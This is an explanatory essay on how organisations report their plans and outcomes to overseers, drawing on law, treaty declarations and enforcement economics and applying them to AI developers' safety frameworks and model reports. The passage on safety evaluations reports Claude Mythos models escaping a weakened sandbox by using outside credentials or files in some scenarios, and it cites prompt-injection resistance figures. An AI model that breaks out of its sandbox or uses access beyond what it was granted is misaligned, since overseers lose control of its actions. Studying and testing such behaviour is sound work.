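# Self-reporting under oversight: records of plans, records of outcomes, and how they are checked

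## What self-reports are and why overseers rely on them

A self-report is a statement an organisation makes about its own conduct to whoever oversees it. Factories report their emissions to environmental agencies, taxpayers report their income, and AI companies report how they test their systems for danger. Self-reports can describe plans or outcomes. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stated that the models it covers undergo evaluations before deployment, meant to show whether they may have reached a new level of risk. On September 3 the company released GPT-6 Astra and reported its test results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It reported that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's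 own tests, Astra also resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in the material it reads, up from 96.23%.

OpenAI said in May that it would test its most advanced models before release, and in September that it had tested this model and found these things. The May statement is a plan-based record, which states what an organisation intends, expects or commits to do. The September statement is an outcome-based record, which states what the organisation did or what happened, and carries a date. In both cases OpenAI is the reporting party, the organisation under scrutiny that writes the report. The recipient is whoever receives the report and relies on it, such as a regulator, a funder, a treaty body or the public. OpenAI was writing for more than one recipient. In announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) presented it as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements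 in California and Europe, and anyone can read it online.

An outcome-based record is false if things did not happen as it describes. OpenAI found such an error in its own card and on September 22 revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well a model handles medical questions, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. A plan-based record cannot be false in this way, because the events it describes have not happened yet when it is written. It can be insincere, if the reporting party never meant to carry out the plan, or it can go unfulfilled. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had committed to evaluating them every three months, and in October 2024 it disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic (2026), a public log of changes to the company's policy, includes this admission and the change to a six-month interval. The delay does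 not make the original commitment a lie. A missed plan is a deviation, a difference between what the organisation planned and what it did, and the recipient needs further evidence about what the author believed at the time before calling the plan dishonest.

The recipient of a self-report has to ask what kind of statement it is, why its author would tell the truth, and what could show it to be false. Even the first question can be hard to answer. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of evaluations from inside the company. The signing was an outcome, but the evaluations were still a plan. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the voluntary agreements but objected that they fell short of a September 12 pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access of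 an employee. OpenAI described the agreements as meeting a different commitment, so whether it kept its word depends on which commitment the agreements are compared with.

### The AI terms

An AI model of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers from data, usually in stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first trained the version of Claude it released on September 1, 2026 on a mix of web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models, and then trained it further to turn it into an assistant with the behaviour the company wanted. Developers save snapshots of the model during training, so a claim about how "the model" performed is incomplete until the developer says which snapshot it tested. Anthropic specifies that its results come from the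 final snapshots unless it says otherwise.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are operations such as addition or multiplication on numbers that can have a fractional part. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for speed, in operations per second. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to give the government information about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure, but a hundred thousand such chips running together at full speed would need less than twelve days.

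A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something dangerous. In one recent example, Anthropic placed its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by getting out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. An evaluation is external when a body other than the developer runs it.

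Developers record their plans and outcomes in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. A model report, often called a system card or model card, describes one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Frameworks consist mostly of plans and model reports mostly of outcomes, though most documents contain some of both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of that first framework, provides for separate documents for plans and outcomes. A "roadmap" sets out the company's safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every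 three to six months, describe its models and safeguards as they stood on a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also undertakes to track and report noteworthy changes if its practice later departs from what a Risk Report describes.

### Why overseers depend on these reports

The most obvious reason overseers rely on self-reports is that the organisation knows things they don't. Kolt and colleagues describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government, and list what developers could report to close it: the design and data of current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety evaluations, incidents and near misses, and cases where internal safeguards failed or nobody applied them. As brief evidence that the deficit matters, they argue that regulators have often been caught off guard, and that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act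 contained nothing about foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which most current AI products run. The paper proposes a reporting scheme but doesn't measure how much governments fail to see, and several of them did the work at Google DeepMind, which is itself a developer. Still, it is hard to think of anyone outside a company who could have compiled the information they list.

An overseer could in principle send inspectors instead of relying on self-reports, but even continuous inspection can miss the most important hazard, as it did in the United States meat industry. By law, government inspectors must be on site continuously in meat processing plants, where they examine carcasses by sight and smell, known as "poke and sniff". *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how faster production lines put new demands on the inspectors' time, while worry grew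 about contamination by microbes, which sight and smell are poor at detecting. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture responded by requiring firms to analyse their own hazards and keep records of how they controlled them.

Inspection of AI models is less extensive than that, and it depends on permission. By May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments of models, some of them before release, under voluntary agreements that then covered five developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Britain's AI Security Institute had usually tested new models before public release. But in September 2026 it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before launch, and its director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given any. Later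 that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to hold back their next models from foreign testers until US authorities had finished with them. By November the institute was testing again. Help Net Security lists it among three outside bodies that examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. An overseer in this position can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model, and then has to rely mostly on the developer's own report until access returns.

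Overseers also rely on self-reports because some facts are known only inside the organisation. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its research staff, which it treats as a threshold for serious risk. Anthropic writes that the most significant evidence was that its employees had used the model extensively in their daily work before release, unobserved by outsiders, and it did not seem close to replacing them. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests, which gave some support to Anthropic's conclusion. But METR explained that it relied primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. It added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's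 policies. Most of the assessment was an expert interpretation of Anthropic's self-report.

Overseers rely on self-reports most when they need to know about plans. An inspector can visit a data centre, but an upcoming training run is still just an intention, so no one else will know about it unless the people planning it disclose it.

Coglianese and Lazer take into account that firms generally know better than the government how to reduce the harm they cause, and have no motive of their own to reveal what they know. An overseer that asks for a report because it lacks this knowledge is therefore also badly placed to judge the answer.

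### Rules about technologies, results and plans

What an organisation reports depends a good deal on what the regulator has told it to do. Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by whether they apply to the planning, acting, or output stage of an organisation's work. Output includes harms such as pollution as well as products.

Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage. The regulator specifies the equipment or steps firms must use, for instance by requiring factories to install a particular pollution control technology. Compliance is comparatively easy to check because the regulator can see whether the equipment is there. But firms may rely on the device and stop looking for manufacturing changes that would use less of the polluting chemical.

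Performance-based regulation applies to outputs. A regulator might limit workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical and leave each firm to decide how to stay under the limit. This gives firms a reason to find the cheapest method that works. It also depends on someone being able to measure the exposure, and Coglianese and Lazer point out that the output that matters is often difficult or prohibitively expensive to measure.

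Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The regulator requires each firm to study its own risks and write its own plan for controlling them. The standard example is Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points, the food-safety rules that followed poke-and-sniff inspection. A meat processor charts its production process and identifies the hazards at every step. It then finds the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, such as a cooking stage, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It also decides how often to check each limit and what to do if it is breached, and it keeps records throughout. The firm needs no approval before it starts, but inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

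Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules are workable if the regulator can measure outputs cheaply, and that one technology rule can fit a whole industry if its firms are similar and their technology is stable. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, other things being equal. They wrote in 2003 about food, chemicals and pollution, but AI development looks like a fairly clear example of this last case, because its methods change within months and a regulator cannot sensibly wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure catastrophic risk. Legislators seem to have reached the same conclusion, since GovAI reports that developers' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that firms will probably not do the costly parts unless the regulator can get them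 to take the public goal seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out.

Each approach produces different records. A limit on exposure requires a record of outcomes, namely the exposure measured on a given day. A planning rule requires a plan, and whether it also produces a record of what happened next depends on how the regulator drafted it. The meat processor's plan comes with a log of checks, which an inspector can compare with the plan. By contrast, the Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse where the chemicals go, write a plan to use less, have a state-authorised planner certify it, and report to the state on their planning. The Act does not require firms to follow their plans, and because the plans count as proprietary, the firms' neighbours cannot read them. Coglianese and Lazer consider this design reasonable,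 on the theory that a firm forced to look for savings will find some it wants to make. But an official could have a complete, certified plan and still be unable to tell from it whether the factory had reduced its use of any chemical.

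## Statements that mix plans with results

The Massachusetts factories label their plans as plans, but other organisations often combine a plan and an outcome in one sentence. Such a sentence is a mixed statement if a reader could mistake one for the other. For example, OpenAI wrote in May that its models undergo evaluations before deployment. Because the sentence is in the present tense, a reader could take it as an account of what the company already did or as a promise about future models. To analyse a mixed statement, a recipient needs more specific categories than plan and outcome.

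### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a factory manager reports to a regulator on the factory's use of a toxic solvent. The manager might write any of the four sentences below, and the regulator would have to test each one differently.

| Kind | Example | What makes it false | When the regulator can check | What evidence settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We expect to use 40 tonnes of solvent next year." | The manager does not expect this | At once for honesty and grounds; after the year ends for accuracy | Internal estimates from the time of writing; later, purchase records |
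| Commitment | "We will use no more than 40 tonnes next year." | The manager does not mean to keep to it | At once for the intention; after the year ends for performance | Budgets and instructions to staff; later, purchase records |
| Standing practice | "We check the tanks for leaks every week." | The factory does not do this, or has stopped | At any time, for the weeks already past | The whole run of inspection logs, or a random sample of it |
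| Dated event | "On 6 May we found a leak and repaired it." | There was no leak or no repair, or the date is wrong | From 6 May onward, while records survive | The log entry, the repair bill, the tank |

The forecast and the commitment contain the same number, but a miss means something different in each case. If the factory uses 43 tonnes, the manager who made the forecast guessed wrong, perhaps because orders rose. The manager who made the commitment had promised to hold the figure down regardless of orders, and owes the regulator an explanation. The extra three tonnes don't make either sentence false.

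Statements about standing practice cause the most trouble, because the present tense doesn't indicate when the practice began or how long it will last. The statement "the factory checks its tanks every week" is false if one week was missed, but one log entry isn't enough to confirm it. If the manager started the weekly checks last Monday, the statement is mostly a commitment to future checks, although it reads like a description of a habit.

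### Can a plan be a false report?

It is tempting to say that a plan cannot be false at all, because the future is open. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A report is false only if it misstates a fact.
2. A fact is something that has happened, or that exists when the author writes.
3. A plan describes only what its author will do later.
4. What the author will do later has not happened and does not yet exist.
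5. So a plan misstates no fact, and cannot be a false report.

Lawyers have made this argument in court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Durland v. United States* (1896), the president of a bond company was accused of using the mail to sell bonds he never meant to honour. His counsel argued that fraud must misrepresent a present or past fact, and that "the mere intention not to carry out a contract" was not enough. The justices disagreed, holding that the mail-fraud statute, which covered any scheme to defraud, applied to promises about the future. But they were ruling on only one statute, and the older rule survived in the law of false pretences. In *Engle v. United States*, a 1919 case about claims made for a new battery, the court still required a false pretence to concern "some subsisting fact, past or present".

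A statement of a plan describes present intention as well as later conduct. A person who announces a plan conveys that they intend to carry it out, and that is already true or false when they write it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a case before England's Court of Appeal, a company's directors had invited the public to lend it money. Their circular stated that the loan would pay for building work, for horses and vans, and for developing a supply of fish, but they wanted it to meet pressing debts. The directors argued that they had stated only an intention. Lord Justice Bowen answered that what a man has in mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". The circular was therefore false when the directors issued it, regardless of how they later spent the money.

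Bowen admitted that a state of mind is very difficult to prove. The judges in this case had unusually good evidence, since the directors had discussed the company's finances at the meeting that adopted the circular and later made admissions under cross-examination. Even so, Bowen called the misstatement only reckless, while Lord Justice Fry thought the directors knew it was false. Few recipients of a safety plan will see board discussions or cross-examine a director. The objection also does not apply to someone who sincerely believes in an unrealistic plan. The justices in *Durland* wrote that they could not have upheld a conviction if the president had believed in his scheme, however visionary it was.

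Under a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Liability for certain statements by issuers* (2024), a forecast in a company's filings counts as fraudulent only if someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or disclosed it other than in good faith. Sincerity alone therefore does not protect a company that had no reasonable basis for its forecast.

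In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how an opinion without grounds can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that an opinion is an untrue statement of fact if the speaker doesn't hold it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can also mislead if a reasonable investor would infer some inquiry behind it and nobody made one. The law firm Morgan Lewis quotes the Court's example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. *Omnicare* concerned an opinion about the present, but the reasoning extends fairly easily to forecasts, since a developer that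 says it expects its next model to be safe gives readers reason to suppose that somebody looked into it.

In February 2026, an Australian court considered whether a company had reasonable grounds for a much longer forecast. Santos, a gas producer, had announced that it would cut its emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040, and a shareholder group, ACCR, sued it for misleading the public. According to MinterEllison's *Greenwashing under scrutiny*, the court required such targets to rest on reasonable grounds at the time the company made them. Ashurst, another law firm, adds that Santos had to produce evidence of those grounds. Santos did so and won. The American rule instead requires the challenger to show that a basis was missing. The Australian rule seems better when the recipient can't see the company's files. But a promise with many conditions is close to a forecast, and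 ACCR complained that the judge had accepted Santos's talk of "a plan to achieve net zero by 2040" in the context of a target that predicted what Santos could do if markets, technologies and regulations emerged as anticipated.

A recipient who has relied on a groundless forecast is no better off if it is called misleading rather than false. The distinction is fair as a point about words, and someone could use it to rescue the argument here.

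Plans also imply present facts about money and people. If a developer writes that six specialists will retest its model next Monday, it implies that it has already employed or engaged them, and a recipient can check that today. Sometimes the sentence includes the present fact. The justices in *Omnicare* imagined a chief executive who says she believes her televisions are the sharpest on the market "because we use a patented technology". If there is no such technology, she has misstated a fact, even if she does believe her televisions are the sharpest.

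But how much a plan implies depends on its date and detail. A plan for 2040 implies hardly anything about staff or budget, unlike a plan for next Monday. The justices also cautioned that an opinion is not misleading merely because the company left out a known fact that pointed the other way. If a developer honestly intends to hire evaluators next year but has not found the money, its plan is weak rather than false.

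A plan is not a false report merely because it was not carried out. But its author may have misstated their intentions, the basis for the plan or the resources available on the day they wrote it, so a recipient who suspects falsehood should look for evidence from that day.

### How US securities law divides a sentence

Forecasts are useful to investors, but they are usually somewhat wrong. In a later case reproduced by FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, considered a profit margin forecast by a company called Zebra that was off by just over one percentage point. The judges called a miss of that size "a long way from fraud". If every miss could lead to a lawsuit, companies would have good reason to stop publishing forecasts.

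In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour, a protection from liability, for what it called forward-looking statements. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78u–5* takes in financial projections, management's plans and objectives for future operations, and the assumptions underlying either. An investor who sues over such a statement can lose in two main ways:

- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" that named important factors which could make the results differ materially.
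- The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. For a statement by a company, this means the knowledge of an executive officer who made or approved it, which spares the court from having to find a state of mind in a whole organisation.

Merely saying that results may vary would do little to meet the requirement of a meaningful caution. A company that depends on one supplier would do better to warn that a delay at that supplier could postpone its product.

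The word "or" joins the two routes, so on a literal reading a company could publish a forecast it knows to be false and still escape liability if its warnings are good enough. The congressional report on the bill, which the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes, supports that reading. It directs courts applying the first route to examine the warning and not the speaker's state of mind. Arguably, though, a warning about what might go wrong is hardly meaningful from a company that knows it already has. In 2007 Paul, Weiss reported that courts still differed over whether the safe harbour covers a knowingly false forecast. A regulator borrowing the idea for safety reports would do well to state in the rule whether such forecasts are protected.

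The protection is also limited to private lawsuits, and it excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering or included in financial statements prepared under standard accounting principles. The section creates no duty to update a forecast, so an old plan can stay on the record after the company has dropped it. Most important here, the safe harbour covers only forward-looking statements, not plain reports about the present.

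The Seventh Circuit considered a statement that mixed plans with results in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008). Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks, and more than half its sales came from the TITAN 5500, a switching system that was almost ten years old. Investors kept asking whether sales of the 5500 had peaked. In February 2001 the company answered that the product was "still going strong". The investors who sued alleged that by then Tellabs had been shipping customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of 5500s they hadn't ordered, to create an illusion of demand.

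Judge Richard Posner, writing for the court, read the phrase as claiming both that current sales were strong and that they would stay strong for at least a time. He ruled that a mixed present and future statement gets no safe harbour for "the part of the statement that refers to the present". The safe harbour still covered the prediction, so to win on that part the investors had to show that Tellabs actually knew it was false. For the claim about current sales, it was enough to show that the company had recklessly disregarded a substantial risk of falsehood. The judges were deciding only whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed, so they took the allegations as given.

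Posner also pointed out that grammar does not settle which part of a statement is about the present and which is a prediction. "Our earnings are certain to double" is a prediction in the present tense. Other courts have used the ruling. According to a 2016 article in the legal journal Insights, the case is an often-cited example, and courts that find a statement mixed often deny protection to the part about the present.

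### Separate declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A court can separate the plans from the results in a statement only after someone has relied on it and sued. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring separate declarations for plans and outcomes. Many chemicals that can go into a weapon also have peaceful uses, so the treaty lets industry handle them and requires each member state to declare what its plants do to the treaty's own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

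Reporting under the Chemical Weapons Convention pairs plans with results most fully for Schedule 2, a list of toxic chemicals and ingredients for making them. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare any site that exceeded a set quantity in any of the past three years or expects to exceed it in the next year. The quantity is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. The deadlines and contents of the declarations for activity in 2027 are as follows.

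| Declaration | Deadline | What it contains for each chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated activities | 2 November 2026, 60 days before the year begins | Amounts the site expects to produce, process or consume, when, and for what purpose |
| Additional plans | Five days before the new activity begins | The activity added since the annual declaration |
| Past activities | 30 March 2028, 90 days after the year ends | Amounts the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose |

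The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) assigns separate cover forms to past activities (B-1), anticipated activities (B-2) and additions (B-3). A state that corrects a declaration sends a replacement page, preferably with the changed figures underlined. Plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals declare past production but not plans, evidently because the drafters thought advance notice was worth the trouble only for the more sensitive chemicals.

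The anticipated declaration also contains some facts about the present. States must give the plant's location, its main activities and its production capacity for each chemical, and inspectors can compare these with the plant as it stands. A large enough anticipated amount makes the site subject to inspection, even if it has produced nothing yet.

The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) warns companies that knowingly giving false or misleading information in the form is an offence, even though the form covers activities planned for the coming year. Officials concede in the same guidance that forecasting a year ahead "may be an extremely difficult task". They ask for an estimate for each quarter, and for a further declaration if the site adds a chemical, changes its purpose or significantly increases the amount. Companies must send the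 further declaration ten days before the activity begins, which leaves the government time to meet the treaty's five-day limit. A site that plans nothing declarable must state this categorically, so that a missing form can't be mistaken for a plan to do nothing.

The Convention demands more of the reporting party than the American safe harbour does. The party has to keep its plan current, and it cannot answer a question about last year by describing its plans. The separation works well partly because both declarations give amounts of a chemical in the same unit, tonnes. Training compute also has a standard unit, but most statements in a model report can't be expressed in one, so writers have to keep plans and outcomes apart through careful wording.

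### Five sentences from a model report

Suppose a developer's model report contains these invented sentences:

- "On 9 March we finished testing the final snapshot for help with biological weapons."
- "We have committed to repeating these tests within six months."
- "The new filter will block almost all harmful requests."
- "Our models undergo external evaluation before release."
- "Safeguards are being activated."

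The sentence about 9 March records a dated event. It is false if the developer finished on another day or tested an earlier snapshot, and the test logs would be enough to determine whether it is true.

"We have committed to repeating these tests" is a commitment, though it too sounds like a record because "have committed" describes a past action. The promise has been made, but the repeat tests are still to come. A recipient could ask now who will run them and with what budget, and ask in six months whether they took place.

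The sentence about the filter is a forecast, even though it contains "will", as commitments often do, because the developer can't decide how inventive its users will be. A trial against thousands of real attempts would be a reasonable basis for that forecast, unlike an engineer's hunch.

"Our models undergo external evaluation" describes a standing practice. The recipient should ask for a list of released models, with the evaluator and evaluation date for each. If the developer has released only one model, or began using outside evaluators last month, the sentence is mostly a commitment.

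"Safeguards are being activated" does not fit any one of the four kinds. It could mean that engineers switched some safeguards on last week, that they are working through a list, or that a manager has approved the work and nobody has begun. It also suggests that the rest will follow soon, but without a date this is not a commitment anyone could check. Posner's method of separating claims about the present from predictions works only if the statement contains a definite claim. Vagueness that misleads a reader may also protect the author. In the Zebra case, investors also challenged the chief executive's statement that a merger of operations was "progressing as planned", and the trial judge dismissed it as puffery, meaning promotional talk too vague for anyone to rely on.

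A developer that wants to be clear would report the result and the plan in separate sentences: "On 9 March we switched on the filter for business customers. We will switch it on for everyone else by 1 April." If it cannot truthfully write the first sentence, it has not switched on the filter for those customers.

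## When an organisation has reason to report its own failures

An organisation that breaks a rule often knows about it before its regulator does. If it keeps quiet, it may escape punishment, so a regulator that wants truthful outcome-based records has to make staying quiet at least as bad for the organisation as confessing. Kaplow and Shavell (1991) worked out how to do this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Their article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1994, and much of the later economics of self-reporting builds on it.

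### The price of a confession

Suppose a factory has broken a pollution rule. The regulator inspects factories with probability p, an inspection always reveals a violation, and the fine is F. A factory that says nothing therefore loses pF on average. Now the regulator offers a lower fine, r, to any violator that reports itself, and promises not to inspect it. A factory that cares only about its average loss will report if

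r ≤ pF

If F is $1,000,000 and p is 0.1, then pF is $100,000. The factory will confess if the reporting fine is $100,000, and stay silent if it is $150,000. (At exactly $100,000 it has no preference, and Kaplow and Shavell follow the convention that it then tells the truth. A cautious regulator could charge $99,000.)

Charging violators who report themselves a tenth of the full fine does not weaken deterrence here. A factory deciding whether to break the rule compares its gain with the cheaper of its two options afterwards, which are to report the violation or to stay silent and risk the full fine. Both now cost $100,000 on average. A factory that would gain $80,000 from the violation obeys the rule with or without the offer, and one that would gain $150,000 breaks it either way. Deterrence would weaken only if the regulator cut the reporting fine further, to $20,000 for example.

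Self-reporting saves the regulator money because it doesn't have to inspect the violators who confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories break the rule, and the regulator inspects a tenth of the factories that haven't confessed. Without self-reporting, that means 100 inspections. With it, all 200 violators confess, and the regulator inspects only 80 of the other 800. Each violator pays a certain fine of $100,000 instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, which benefits any firm that dislikes risk. The regulator collects $20 million in fines on average under both systems.

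The 80 inspections have to continue even though they never find anything if everything works. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, compare this readiness to inspect to a peacetime military, and suggest that people who praise the savings from disclosure tend to forget the cost of staying ready.

Getting honest reports is harder when violations vary in seriousness, because a factory that has committed a serious violation can confess to a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to inspect factories that report minor violations too, just often enough that lying doesn't pay. Suppose the fine for a reported violation is $100,000 if it is serious and $20,000 if it is minor, and a factory caught lying pays $1 million in total. The regulator then has to inspect 10% of the factories that report nothing and about 8.2% of those that report a minor violation. Confessing to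 a minor violation should therefore reduce a factory's chance of inspection only slightly. The regulator doesn't need to inspect factories that admit to a serious violation, since they have nothing worse to hide.

Kaplow and Shavell proved that a regulator can keep behaviour the same and spend less, but a regulator free to choose a new inspection rate may not want to. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, found that compliance may then rise or fall, depending on how competitive the industry is and whether larger firms cost more to audit.

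### When a truthful report costs more than the fine

So far the only price of confessing has been the reporting fine. In practice a truthful report can bring other losses, such as a delayed product release. Call the extra cost D, and let L stand for whatever detection would cost the organisation on top of the fine, such as lawsuits and lost customers. The organisation now reports if

r + D ≤ p(F + L)

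Suppose an AI developer discovers a serious flaw in a model a week before launch. Reporting it would delay the release and cost $5 million. The fine for hiding it is $1 million, and exposure would cost another $2 million in lost business. Even if the regulator waives the fine for developers that report and is certain to find the flaw eventually, hiding it costs $2 million less than reporting it. More generally, the probability of detection, p, can't exceed 1, so if the cost of delay (D) is greater than the fine plus the lost business (F + L), hiring more inspectors can't make reporting the cheaper choice.

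The developer's choice depends heavily on when the regulator would find the flaw. If the regulator would find it before launch and impose the same delay, the developer loses the $5 million whether it confesses or is caught. If we ignore other losses, it then confesses when p is at least 5/6, or about 83%, which is a demanding but possible detection rate. If the regulator would find the flaw only after launch, the developer has already made its sales, so the threat of delay gives it no reason to confess.

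The $1 million fine matches the most that California can charge a developer for a single violation of its AI law, SB 53. A short delay to a leading model could plausibly cost many times that. A regulator therefore has to raise the penalty for silence, detect failures sooner, or make honest reporting cheaper. *Truth or Consequences?* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) offers some support for the last option. It addresses why so many firms meet pollution standards when the expected penalties are low. Adding self-reporting and enforcement power to the standard model showed that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for non-compliance produce *more* compliance. This is presumably because lower fines make firms more willing to report violations, which the regulator can then order them to stop.

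### An honest report from a dirty factory

Punishing false reports may not improve the conduct that the reports describe, as Harford (1987) showed in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*. In his model, a firm decides how much to pollute and, separately, how much to report. It pays a fine on any excess pollution it reports. If the regulator catches it under-reporting, it also pays the fine on the hidden part and a penalty for the false report.

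Suppose the limit is 50 tonnes and the fine is $1,000 for each tonne above it. A firm emits 80 tonnes and reports 60. If it emits one more tonne and reports one more, it is still hiding 20 tonnes, so its chance of getting caught and its penalty for hiding are unchanged. The extra tonne costs it only the $1,000 fine. The firm will cut its pollution until removing another tonne would cost more than $1,000, regardless of how severely the regulator punishes false reports. A heavier penalty for under-reporting might make it report 75 tonnes instead of 60, but it would still emit 80.

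Harford's general condition is that the cost of removing the last tonne equals

p × (marginal fine at the actual level) + (1 − p) × (marginal fine at the reported level)

where p is the chance that the regulator catches the under-reporting. With a flat rate per tonne the two marginal fines are the same and p drops out. The result fails if the fine per tonne rises with the size of the excess, because p then affects the price of polluting. It also fails if the firm reports exactly 50 tonnes and hides all its excess. And Harford credits another economist, L. Martin, with showing that it fails if the chance of detection depends on the *share* of pollution that the firm hides, since hiding 20 tonnes out of 81 is a slightly smaller share than 20 out of 80.

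Two further findings show how higher penalties can work against a regulator. Under a flat rate, raising the fine for excess pollution reduces pollution but gives the firm reason to hide more of it. When fines rise with the excess and the chance of detection depends strongly on how much the firm hides, a tougher penalty for under-reporting can increase pollution.

AI safety failures rarely come with a price per unit, and a developer that hides a problem is more likely to report full compliance than to admit to part of it. Harford's separation does not hold in this case, so better detection should affect how developers behave as well as what they report. I wouldn't put too much weight on this, though, because the firm in Harford's model knows exactly how much it pollutes, while a developer may not know the extent of its own failures.

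Firms can also spend money to avoid getting caught. Suppose the factory in the first example can pay $30,000 to hide its violation, which halves its chance of detection to 5%. Staying silent now costs it $80,000 on average, so it will confess only if the reporting fine is $80,000 or less. In *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, Innes (2001) pointed out that a violator who confesses doesn't spend the $30,000, which would have had no social benefit. He also pointed out that the government can sometimes deter the same offences with less enforcement effort. Rablen and Samuel mention another benefit from Innes's earlier work, which is that firms that report their violations always clean up, while without self-reporting, firms do so only once the regulator catches them.

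### Why a firm may prefer not to look

All of this assumes that the organisation knows what it has done. Often it has to find out, which is expensive. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four plants in Texas.

Investigating its own conduct can also expose a firm to penalties. During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. It told the state, which would never have known otherwise, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico discussed the lesson other firms were likely to draw, that an internal investigation raises the chance that a regulator will discover whatever the firm doesn't fix. The investigation leaves documents that the regulator may obtain and employees who may talk.

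In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting a harm if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. Suppose the harm amounts to $1 million. For a firm that knows about the harm to take it fully into account, the fine must be about $3.33 million, which makes the expected fine $1 million. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000. If the repair would cost $700,000, finding and fixing the problem would make society $300,000 better off, less the cost of investigating. But it would make the firm at least $200,000 worse off, so the firm doesn't investigate. If the repair would cost $2 million, the firm wouldn't make it even if it knew about the harm, so investigating would only double its expected fine.

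The obvious remedy is to fine firms more if they didn't investigate. Here the fine would be $3.33 million for a firm that had investigated and $6.67 million for one that hadn't, so both would expect to pay $1 million and not investigating would save a firm nothing. But regulators can seldom see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three things regulators could observe instead.

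One is how the regulator detected the violation. Suppose that 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20% of the firms that didn't investigate. The regulator can then set the fine at one and one-third times the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't. (The paper gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and one-third.) Both kinds of firm again expect to pay the harm they caused. Treating an incriminating memo as grounds for leniency is rather odd, but it makes sense here because the memo is evidence that the firm investigated.

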